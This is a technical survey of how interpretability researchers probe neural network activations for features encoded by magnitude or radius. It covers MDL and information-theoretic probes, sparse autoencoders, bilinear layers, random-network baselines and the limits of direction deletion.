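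Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and each takes 1 bit to encode until the probe learns the pattern. After that, the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and each label takes 0.152 bits. If one probe learns the pattern from the first 100 labels, its total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If another probe needs 800 labels, its total is about 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first needs far less data.

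Voita and Titov applied this to the tagging tasks of Hewitt and Liang, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real, random labels | Thousands of bits: real, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7%, 96.3% | 173, 302 |
| 1 | 97.5%, 91.9% | 96, 515 |
| 2 | 97.3%, 89.4% | 115, 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the real labels took far fewer bits to encode. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels, gave similar results. Code lengths were also stable across ten multilayer probes of different sizes and depths, while accuracy varied.

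Code length can be used to compare different types of probe on a magnitude-coded feature. If activations lie on two shells, a distance probe should need few examples and produce a short code, while a full quadratic probe should need many more examples. A short code from the distance probe would support the shape it assumes for the feature. However, the sender and receiver of the code have to agree on a type of probe in advance. If they chose a linear probe, the labels for the two shells would never compress, even though another type of probe could read the feature easily.

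### Are more capable probes better?

In a reply to Hewitt and Liang, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always choose the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R, which is the reduction in uncertainty about T from knowing R:

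I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average log loss on new data. No probe can have a loss below H(T | R), so each one gives a lower bound on the information, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound.

The two shells strongly support this view. If the classes are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit. The best linear probe under log loss outputs a probability of one half for every activation. Its loss is then 1 bit per label, so its estimate of the information is 0. A quadratic probe can bring the loss close to 0, so its estimate can be close to the correct value of 1 bit.

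But the argument also undermines mutual information as a measure of representations. BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If every sentence gets different activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would then give the same score for BERT as for the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

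They also proposed comparing BERT with a "control function" that keeps each word's identity and discards its context. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

The two sides of this dispute are closer on method than they appear to be. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, and randomising the representation are equivalent controls. The two sides disagree more deeply about what a probe is for. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) ranks probes by their estimates of mutual information, but acknowledges that this differs from finding out how a representation is organised. Whether a feature is magnitude-coded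 is a question about organisation. A large multilayer probe can establish that the information is present, but only a probe with a restricted functional form can test whether it is encoded as a radius.

### Flexible maps and interventions

Flexibility causes the same problem for interventions, even though they test what the network does with an activation. Sutter and colleagues prove that unrestricted non-linear maps can match almost any network to any algorithm. Their interventions swap coordinates between inputs, as distributed alignment search does, but allow any invertible map where that method uses a rotation. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always have different activations and that, in each layer, every possible output has some activation that leads to it. An unrestricted map can then rearrange the activations so that every swap produces an activation that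 leads to the desired output.

The experiments used an invertible neural network as the map and tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The map matched the proposed algorithm perfectly in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map matched it almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

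The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but doesn't show that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. These limits may be less reassuring than they sound, because the maps learned in the experiments succeeded on held-out examples. But simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so a restricted map can still distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. For a magnitude-coded feature, one such restriction is to change only the radius within a fixed plane.

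## Can sparse autoencoders and other decompositions find what a linear probe misses?

A sparse autoencoder can make some magnitude-coded features linearly readable, because it usually represents the two ends of an axis with two separate non-negative numbers. This helps with an absolute value or a radius in a few dimensions, although the feature may not get its own latent. It does not help with an onion representation. Most of these predictions follow from simple arithmetic, and experiments have tested only some of them. Bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of linear functions of their input, offer another approach, because researchers can read squared quantities directly from their weights.

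### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations without using any labels. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, usually many more than the activation has entries, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form, which has two steps:

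zᵢ = σ(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The encoder subtracts a learned centre b from the activation x, takes the dot product with a learned vector eᵢ and adds a constant cᵢ. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero, and the rest are the values of the active latents. A linear decoder maps these values to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a penalty on active latents.

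Suppose the dictionary has the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the encoder uses the same four vectors, all constants are zero and σ is a ReLU. The activation (3, −1) has dot products of 3, −3, −1 and 1 with these directions, so the latents are 3, 0, 0 and 1. The decoder adds 3 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, −1), which gives back (3, −1).

### Shrinkage

The original penalty was proportional to the sum of the latents, which made them too small. If a latent should have the value a, and its direction is perpendicular to the others, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true value of 3 becomes 2.8, a value of 1 becomes 0.8, and anything below 0.2 becomes 0.

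Gated sparse autoencoders, published in May 2024, avoid this by using one part of the encoder to select which latents are active and another to set their values. The penalty applies only to the first part. JumpReLU autoencoders, published two months later, leave a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and set it to zero otherwise. Their penalty counts active latents regardless of their size. TopK autoencoders need no penalty because they keep only the k largest values.

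For magnitude-coded features, shrinkage is less of a problem than the cut-off for small values. Shrinkage subtracts the same amount from 1 and 3, so a linear probe on the latents can still tell them apart. The remedies don't remove the cut-off. If the loss includes a penalty of λ = 0.4 for each active latent, keeping a latent with value a reduces the loss only when a² is greater than 0.4, so a must be above about 0.63.

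*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on the latents of eight sparse autoencoder designs, including gated, JumpReLU and TopK. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### An absolute value becomes two latents

Any number p satisfies

|p| = ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p)

A sparse autoencoder with a latent for each end of an axis computes the two terms on the right. In the simplified version of BlueDot's classifier, where food set the sign of a projection and country set its size, the latents would be:

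| The text mentions | Projection | Positive latent | Negative latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food but no country | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A country but no food | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A linear probe cannot detect country from the projection, but it can from the latents, by checking whether their sum is below 2.

However, neither latent represents country. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. Here, one latent's top texts would mention food but no country, and the other's would mention neither. If mentioning a country moved the projection to zero, both latents would be inactive on texts that mention one, and no list of strongly activating texts would reveal the feature. A researcher would find it only by training a probe on the latents with labels for country, since the probe can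 give both latents negative weights.

The autoencoder also has to split the activations at the right point. If the activations are 8, 9, 11 and 12, and the feature depends on their distance from 10, the autoencoder's centre b has to be near 10. With b = 0, one latent could reconstruct all four values, and a linear probe on that latent would fail as it did on the activations.

Some researchers regard splitting a concept's positive and negative ends into separate latents as a defect. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that the two ends of a concept such as sentiment belong together. Its autoencoder keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one latent can represent both ends. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses one latent for both ends, noting that separate latents take twice as many dictionary entries.

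If an autoencoder has signed latents, a linear probe on them still fails to recover the absolute value of p, because the latent is p itself. Researchers who use such an autoencoder should therefore also give the probe the absolute value of each latent.

Signed latents have had mixed results in general. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they reduced reconstruction error by 30% to 40% on synthetic data but increased it on activations from a language model and a vision model. They also made the learned dictionaries more consistent across training runs.

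A probe on latents is a non-linear probe on the original activations. Like a quadratic probe, it can therefore detect a property that the network never uses, such as strong sentiment, whether positive or negative.

### A radius needs more latents

In a plane, the four latents from the first example add up to |x₁| + |x₂|. On a circle of radius r, this sum varies between r and 1.41r, depending on the angle. Radii of 1 and 2 therefore give sums of 1 to 1.41 and 2 to 2.83, which a threshold separates perfectly. Radii of 1 and 1.3 give overlapping sums, but eight evenly spaced latents would separate these two radii by reducing the variation with angle to about 8%.

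The same approach works in 64 dimensions, where the sum is about 6.4 ± 0.2 for radius 1 and 12.8 ± 0.4 for radius 2. But it takes 128 latents, half of which are active at any time. Some sparse autoencoders for language models allow only 64 active latents per activation, so one such feature could use all of them.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath ran the closest test of this prediction in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). They trained autoencoders of many sizes on points from a single synthetic feature. When the points' distance from zero varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents for a feature with d dimensions. They think the autoencoders probably learned one latent for each end of each axis, as in the examples above.

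When all the points were at distance 1, the loss could keep falling for much longer as latents were added. On higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents, as the autoencoders covered the surface with smaller and smaller patches.

The difference probably arises because a latent's threshold applies to the projection onto its direction, not to the angle from it. If the threshold is 0.9, a latent is active within 26° of its direction at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. A latent can therefore cover a small, fixed patch only if the radius hardly varies. When the radius carries information, it varies, and a simple set of axes works better.

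This result is encouraging for anyone looking for a radius, but Michaud and colleagues trained each autoencoder on only one feature. They also simulated how an autoencoder might divide its latents among many features. If one very common feature can absorb latents indefinitely, an autoencoder with 100 million latents may discover only 3 million features.

### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for multidimensional features in real models. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can divide it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be stored as a reducible feature, with one axis each. A circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate restricts the other to two values.

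Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would often have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected an autoencoder to learn many similar directions within the plane. To find such features, they grouped latents whose directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the result. They found circles for weekdays, months and years in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles in calendar arithmetic.

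This grouping method may miss a feature stored as an absolute value. The latents for the two ends of an axis point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1, and the method puts them in different groups unless other latents connect them.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, compared several ways to group latents and found that cosine similarity worked poorly, while methods based on which latents are active together did better. One of these, the Ising model, also identifies latents that exclude each other, as latents for opposite ends of an axis do.

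They also found that real autoencoders represent curved features less neatly than the synthetic results suggest. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many latents it took to rebuild features such as temperature, colour and weekday. Each feature took many more latents to rebuild than the number of dimensions it occupied. Many latents overlapped, and each covered only part of the feature. For the year feature, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit.

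The latents could therefore encode a radius together even if no single latent encodes it alone. A probe that uses only a few latents might miss part of the circle and do badly on texts that fall there.

The weekday circle may itself contain a magnitude code. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave language models sentences expressing different degrees of certainty about a day, such as one saying that a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday. Uncertainty moved the activation mainly along the line between the centre and one day, rather than around the circle to a point between the two days.

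If the same holds for every day, the radius shows how certain the text is about the day, and the angle shows which day it favours. A linear probe restricted to the plane could read the day but not the certainty, provided all seven days were equally common. An autoencoder with one latent for each day would make certainty readable as the sum of the seven latents. A probe on the full activation might still read the certainty, since the model could represent words such as "sometimes" along another direction.

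### Whole-vector norms and onions

The norm of the whole activation affects every active latent. If the encoder has no constants and its centre is at zero, doubling an activation doubles all its latents. With the four-latent dictionary, the latents add up to 7 for both (3, 4) and (−3, −4), but only 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8). A linear probe on the latents can therefore detect the long vectors, which a linear probe on the activations could not. In a larger dictionary, the sum also depends on which features are present, so it would be a noisier measure of length.

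No latent represents an activation's norm by itself. Scaling each activation to norm 1 before training the autoencoder removes this information from the latents completely. Multiplying every activation by the same constant keeps it, because the ratios between the norms stay the same.

An onion representation is harder to decompose because each direction has only one coefficient, however many items it stores. If the sequence B, B, A is stored at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the latent for B has the value 1.1, which combines the first and second positions. An autoencoder could separate the positions by learning a different latent for every sequence, but nine positions and 30 possible tokens allow about 20 trillion sequences.

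The training objective also penalizes an autoencoder little for losing the later items. In the toy memory that Csordás and colleagues built, each scale is 0.4 times the one before. If nine tokens are all different and have perpendicular vectors, the first three account for 99.6% of the squared norm, so an autoencoder could lose the other six and still appear to reconstruct the activations almost perfectly.

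An encoder that chooses latents one at a time might do better. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse coding, picks the best-matching direction, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what is left. This resembles peeling an onion, except that the algorithm subtracts the whole projection onto the chosen direction, so for the sequence B, B, A it would remove both copies of B in the first step.

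### Do latents beat probes on activations?

If magnitude-coded features are common, probes on latents should often succeed where linear probes on activations fail. Kantamneni and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting front-page headlines or identifying text written by an AI. They took activations from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and used autoencoders with about 16,000 to 1 million latents.

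For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. This selection can find an absolute value that is split across two latents, one for each sign. If a feature is on at ±3 and off at 0, with both signs equally common, each latent averages 1.5 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on average, sparse autoencoder latents did worse than logistic regression on the original activations. This was also true when they limited the number of training examples, made one class rare or corrupted some of the labels.

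They also asked whether latents would help a researcher who already had five other methods, including a multilayer probe and decision trees. For each task, the researcher would use the method with the highest AUC on validation data. Latents had the highest validation AUC in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered the average AUC on test data.

This suggests that magnitude codes are not a major obstacle for linear probes on tasks like these. It is weaker evidence about features in general, because people chose the tasks and may have favoured properties that linear probes can already detect. An average could also hide a few large exceptions. A more direct test would be to look for tasks where logistic regression is near chance on activations but accurate on latents.

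Latents can also fail because they are too specific. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the texts were translated into French.

Even when a latent seems to represent something, the model may not have learned it in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well the description predicted where the latent was active. The scores were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially with larger models.

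Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. Because a ReLU encoder can split an axis in any network, researchers who find a magnitude in an autoencoder's latents should repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

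Autoencoders never reconstruct a language model's activations perfectly, but the error may not consist entirely of non-linear features. Engels and colleagues studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. A linear probe predicted the error's squared norm even better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of the variance.

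The researchers tested whether shrinkage explains the predictable part of the error and found that it was not the main cause. Shrinkage can make the error predictable because if every latent were 10% too small and the centre were zero, the error would be exactly 0.1x, which is linear in x. The researchers think the predictable part includes linear features that the autoencoder has not yet learned.

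A linear probe can predict the squared norm of the error well if each missing feature is either absent or present at a fixed positive strength. Suppose two perpendicular features are missing from the dictionary, with strengths of 2 and 3 when present. The squared norm of the error is then 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is present, and 13 when both are. The linear score 2p₁ + 3p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the projections onto the two features, gives the same numbers.

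A linear feature can produce the other part of the error, which Engels and colleagues call "nonlinear". For example, if an autoencoder ignores projections below 1, a feature with projections of 0, 0.5 and 2 leaves errors of 0, 0.5 and 0, which are not a linear function of the projection. As dictionaries grew, the nonlinear error in the middle layers they studied stayed about the same size, provided the number of active latents was constant. Autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error also learned less interpretable latents than autoencoders trained on the linear error.

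Two latents can reconstruct an absolute value exactly, so the reconstruction error is a poor place to look for one. A low error therefore does not show that all the features are linear.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) makes the stronger claim that networks encode relationships between features as well as the features themselves, partly in non-linear form. To test this on OpenLLaMA-3B, Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents and then a second network to predict the autoencoder's errors. One component of the second network was linear in the latents, and another multiplied pairs of latents. Together they reduced the error by 23%, but the non-linear component accounted for only 4.5% of that improvement.

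The autoencoder's decoder is already linear in the latents, so adding the linear component amounts to using a different decoder and is not evidence of a new kind of encoding. The original decoder may also have been poorly suited to this test, in which Claflin kept only the 250 largest latents for each activation.

Training everything together reduced the reconstruction error by 41%. Claflin also measured how much the model's predictions changed when reconstructions replaced the original activations. The linear component alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the non-linear component alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Most of what the non-linear component captured was therefore also available to the linear one.

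Intervening on one of the learned "integration" features changed the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that was not simply additive (p = 0.027). This evidence is modest because Claflin chose the feature from 7,500 candidates for its strong response to those categories.

Even a stronger result would provide little evidence about magnitude codes, because the non-linear component in its standard form multiplies different latents together but omits their squares. The latents for the two ends of an axis are never active at the same time, so their product is zero whatever the absolute value. The component is better suited to finding interactions between two features, such as an XOR.

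### Reading squares from a bilinear layer

A quadratic probe can square a projection even if the network never does. Bilinear layers avoid this problem because the squares come from the network's own weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers of the form

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each entry of g is the product of two linear functions of x. If both functions are x₁, the entry is x₁². Adding this to a second entry, x₂², gives the exact squared radius in the x₁–x₂ plane, which a ReLU layer can only approximate.

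Any weighted sum of the entries of g can be written as xᵀQx, where the matrix Q depends only on the weights. A researcher can therefore choose an output, such as the score for one class, compute its Q and find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, as for a quadratic probe. This requires no labels or activations.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on a task whose answer they knew. An image classifier had to output "true" if a picture resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or the same image with light and dark reversed. The two images lie on opposite sides of a uniform grey, so the network could solve the task with a squared projection measured from that grey. Using the weights alone, the decomposition recovered this absolute-value feature as one large positive eigenvalue whose eigenvector matched the target image. The other eigenvalues were close to zero.

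The method also worked on ordinary digit recognition. Most eigenvalues were very small, and keeping only a few eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks of the same size learned similar leading eigenvectors in separate training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

The researchers combined this approach with sparse autoencoders in a language model and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after "not". The circuit depends on an interaction between two features, not a magnitude, but the same weights could represent either.

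The main drawback is that the network has to use bilinear layers. Many current language models use a related design, SwiGLU, which applies a nonlinear function to one of the two linear functions, so the output is not an exact quadratic form. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear language models reached the same loss for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. But researchers would still have to train new models or replace layers in existing ones.

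The decomposition also describes only what a layer computes from its input, so it would miss a magnitude that the layer copies or ignores, even if a probe could read it. An autoencoder with quadratic latents could search the activations themselves, and in 2025 Dooms and Gauderis proposed bilinear autoencoders for finding curved features. A single quadratic latent can represent a squared radius in any number of dimensions, whereas an ordinary autoencoder needs two latents per axis.

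## What can a probe's success or failure establish about a hidden layer?

A linear probe's success shows that a linear classifier can read a feature from a layer's activations, at least on inputs like those in the test. It does not show that training put the feature there or that later layers use it. Failure shows even less, because a linear probe can score at chance for several reasons even when the feature is present.

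### Random networks can pass the test

Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself, but a linear probe can also succeed simply because the layer is wide. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough random network.

Suppose each entry of a layer is a random non-linear function of the input. The proof covers any property that equals a weighted average over all the functions the layer could have drawn. A layer with d entries holds a sample of d such functions, and a linear probe can compute the weighted average over that sample. Like the error of any sample average, its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. To keep the total error for k properties below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

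d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ)

where K limits how large the functions' values can get and R² limits the average squared weight. If K and R are both 1, two properties with a total error of 0.01 and a probability of 95% need at most 4,000 entries.

If one layer stores a feature in the magnitude of its activations, such as their squared radius, a wide random layer after it can make that magnitude linearly readable. A linear probe's success on the later layer therefore doesn't show that training produced a linear code.

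### Three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this case with a "linear world model", in which an activation is a linear function of the factors that generated the input, plus a small remainder. A linear probe succeeds in both cases, so they propose three further measurements:

- *Reverse predictivity.* The researcher predicts the activations from the factors instead of the factors from the activations. Reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that the factors explain. With r independent factors, it cannot exceed the share carried by the r leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.
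- *Spectral concentration.* For each of those r components, the researcher measures how much of its variance is a linear function of the factors, then averages the results.
- *Transfer.* The researcher trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different drawing style.

Suppose a layer has four independent entries, two of which equal the factors. A linear probe reads the factors perfectly however much the other two entries vary, but the new measurements change:

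| Variance of the factors' entries | Variance of the other entries | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 1 each | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 each | 9 each | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

To try the diagnostics where they knew the answer, Kutluozen and colleagues drew pairs of numbers from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions. The results went into a two-layer ReLU network. They left some networks random and trained others so that a linear readout recovered the original pair. Some of the training runs used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

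| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Random | About 1 | About 0.2 |

A probe could already read the factors almost perfectly from random networks with a width of about 100. Weight decay probably raises reverse R² because it penalizes the large weights needed to read a factor from a direction with little variance, so training moves the factors into directions with more variance.

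The other two diagnostics worked less well in wide networks. The spectral concentration of random networks rose from 0.31 at width 64 to 0.71 at width 1,024, and their transfer scores also approached those of the trained networks. At the largest width in this simulation, only reverse predictivity still clearly separated random networks from trained ones.

### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then generated scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions depend on 12 numbers. They drew every scene in two styles and compared pretrained image models with random copies of the same architecture. DINOv3 learns from images without labels, CLIP learns to match images with captions, and ResNet-50 is the older image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed. Each cell gives the pretrained model first and the random copy second:

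| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91, 0.66 | 0.188, 0.023 | 0.31, 0.04 | 0.26, 0.03 | 0.46, 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87, 0.45 | 0.174, 0.020 | 0.27, 0.04 | 0.21, 0.02 | 0.34, 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.325, 0.220 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.27, 0.46 |

In DINOv3, positions account for about eight times as much of the variance in the pretrained model as in the random copy, but this is still less than a third of the ceiling, the most variance they could account for. In photographs of celebrities, 40 attributes such as hair colour reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling in pretrained models and 7% to 11% in random ones. Positions are also read more accurately in larger DINOv3 models, even though they account for a smaller share of the variance there.

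ResNet-50 shows why a random baseline matters. Its forward R² is 0.93, but its random copy scores 0.95, so the high score is not strong evidence of learning. The study's counts exclude ResNet-50, however, because the random copy uses untrained normalisation statistics.

The baseline also has to be fair. With a fixed ridge penalty, the random copy of DINOv3 scored only 0.33, half its score with a cross-validated penalty. Its activations have much less variance than the pretrained model's, so the same penalty restricts its probe more.

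High scores on the diagnostics don't prove learning either. On simple images of coloured 3D shapes, the pretrained and random versions of DINOv3 both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the random one had a reverse R² of 0.67 and the pretrained one only 0.11. A few factors account for most of the variation between pixels in such images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well.

A low score also does not show that a factor is unimportant to the layer. The diagnostics are linear, and Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a factor stored faithfully along a curve scores low too. Suppose a layer stores a hue θ as (cos θ, sin θ), with θ spread evenly from −180° to 180°. Forward R² for θ is then 0.61 and reverse R² is 0.30, although the hue completely determines the activation. Both scores rise to 1 if the researcher uses (cos θ, sin θ) as the target instead of θ.

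Reverse R² is even lower when the feature is a radius. If activations are spread evenly around a centre, their average is the same at every radius, so reverse R² is 0 even if only the radius and the angle affect the layer.

### Deleting a direction doesn't delete the feature

None of these measurements shows whether a model uses a feature. The usual test, deleting the probe's direction, can mislead, as *Refit the Probe* shows with a two-dimensional example. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no feature y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. The feature is therefore still in the layer, whether performance collapses because later layers rely on the first entry or stays the same because they rely on the second.

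A researcher can detect whether a feature is still decodable after a deletion by training a new probe on the edited activations. *Refit the Probe* applied this test to small transformers, Mamba models and recurrent networks trained to track a running state. For the nesting depth of brackets in a transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For the parity of a string of bits in Mamba, accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original value.

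A stronger test repeats the process, deleting one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance or a limit of 100 directions runs out. The experimenter then deletes all those directions while the network runs, and compares the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. The table gives averages over four training runs, with performance lost as a share of the network's margin above chance:

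| Network and task | Directions deleted | Accuracy of a new probe | Performance lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 0.517 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, parity | 96 | 0.656 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| LSTM, parity | 100 | 0.859 | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, bracket depth | 100 | 0.314 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

Deleting a single direction had lowered performance on parity by at most 4.9%, which alone would have suggested that the networks hardly used what the probes read. The Mamba-2 result is the clearest evidence that they did use it, because a new probe could find almost nothing after the deletion. In the LSTM, a new probe was still 86% accurate, so the loss shows that the network needed the deleted directions but doesn't show that it needed every copy of the feature. For bracket depth, deleting any 100 of the 128 directions does severe damage. The choice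 of directions mattered much more when only 32 were deleted, where the figures were 82.9% and 3.8%.

In one Mamba run, deleting 23 directions left a new linear probe close to chance on parity (0.514, where guessing gives 0.5), but the network still solved the task as well as before. The network may have used a non-linear copy of parity, but confirming this would require a non-linear probe.

This procedure cannot test a feature that is stored only as distance from a shared centre. The first linear probe would score at chance, so the procedure would stop without deleting anything. To remove the feature, the experimenter has to set every activation's distance from the centre to the same constant, then check that a refitted quadratic probe can no longer predict the feature.

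Later layers can also restore what an edit removes, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) deleted a direction at all 80 layers of a language model. The direction was derived from responses in which the model "derailed". The experiment was run twice, each time with the direction fitted on one half of the prompts and tested on the other. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 in the other. When a random direction was deleted instead, the counts were 19 and 23. This result shows that the behaviour depends on the direction, even if a refitted probe could still find the feature elsewhere.

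A probe and the model's output can also depend on different parts of the network. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's output, for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For all four concepts, removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score flipped none of the outputs, while removing those that contributed only to the output flipped all of them. In the toxicity test, this second removal changed the probe's score by just 0.002, so the score gave almost no indication that the outputs had flipped.

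### Why a probe might score at chance

When a linear probe fails, the feature may be absent. The feature could also be encoded in a form that the probe cannot read, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, the label may be wrong, or there may be too little data.

A probe's score can fall because of the data, even when the model hasn't changed. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), Hai and Li trained linear probes on six language models to tell apart sentences about different groups, defined by gender, race, religion or age. When every sentence contained a word that identified the group, AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When they mixed in neutral sentences with random labels, so that only 30% of the sentences identified a group, AUC on 300 sentences fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

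Most of this fall is unavoidable. Let α be the share of sentences that identify a group, and suppose a probe separates these perfectly and scores neutral sentences in between. Given one sentence from each class, the probe ranks them correctly unless both are neutral, when it has to guess. The best possible AUC is therefore

1 − (1 − α)²/2

which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, a non-linear probe cannot do better.

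A small sample can hide a real signal. If scores have nothing to do with the labels and the classes are equally common, the AUC on n test examples has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), or 0.058 for n = 100. An AUC of 0.55 on 100 sentences could therefore easily be due to chance. Cross-validation adds more variation, so Hai and Li set their detection threshold as if the standard deviation were 1.4 times as large.

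The same arithmetic gives a minimum sample size. With perfectly separable groups, an ideal probe, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, a test needs about 230 sentences if 10% of them identify a group and about 21,000 if 1% do. If the two groups overlap heavily, with centres only s standard deviations apart, the formula is roughly

n ≈ (5.1/(sα))²

Hai and Li conclude that a null result from a sample smaller than their formula requires means the audit is "underpowered", not that the model is "unbiased". A feature stored as distance from a shared centre has no linear signal (s = 0), so the formula gives no finite sample size, and collecting more data would not help a linear probe find the feature.

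A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT with the diluted labels. The best layer was never the last and was often one of the first two. Its AUC was 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the last layer's. *Refit the Probe* adds that the layer with the best probe may not be the best one to edit. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

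Software can also return a different activation from the one the researcher intended. For Pythia, the last entry in the usual list of hidden states comes after the final normalisation layer. A researcher who looked there for a feature stored in the norm would miss it, because that layer had already removed it.

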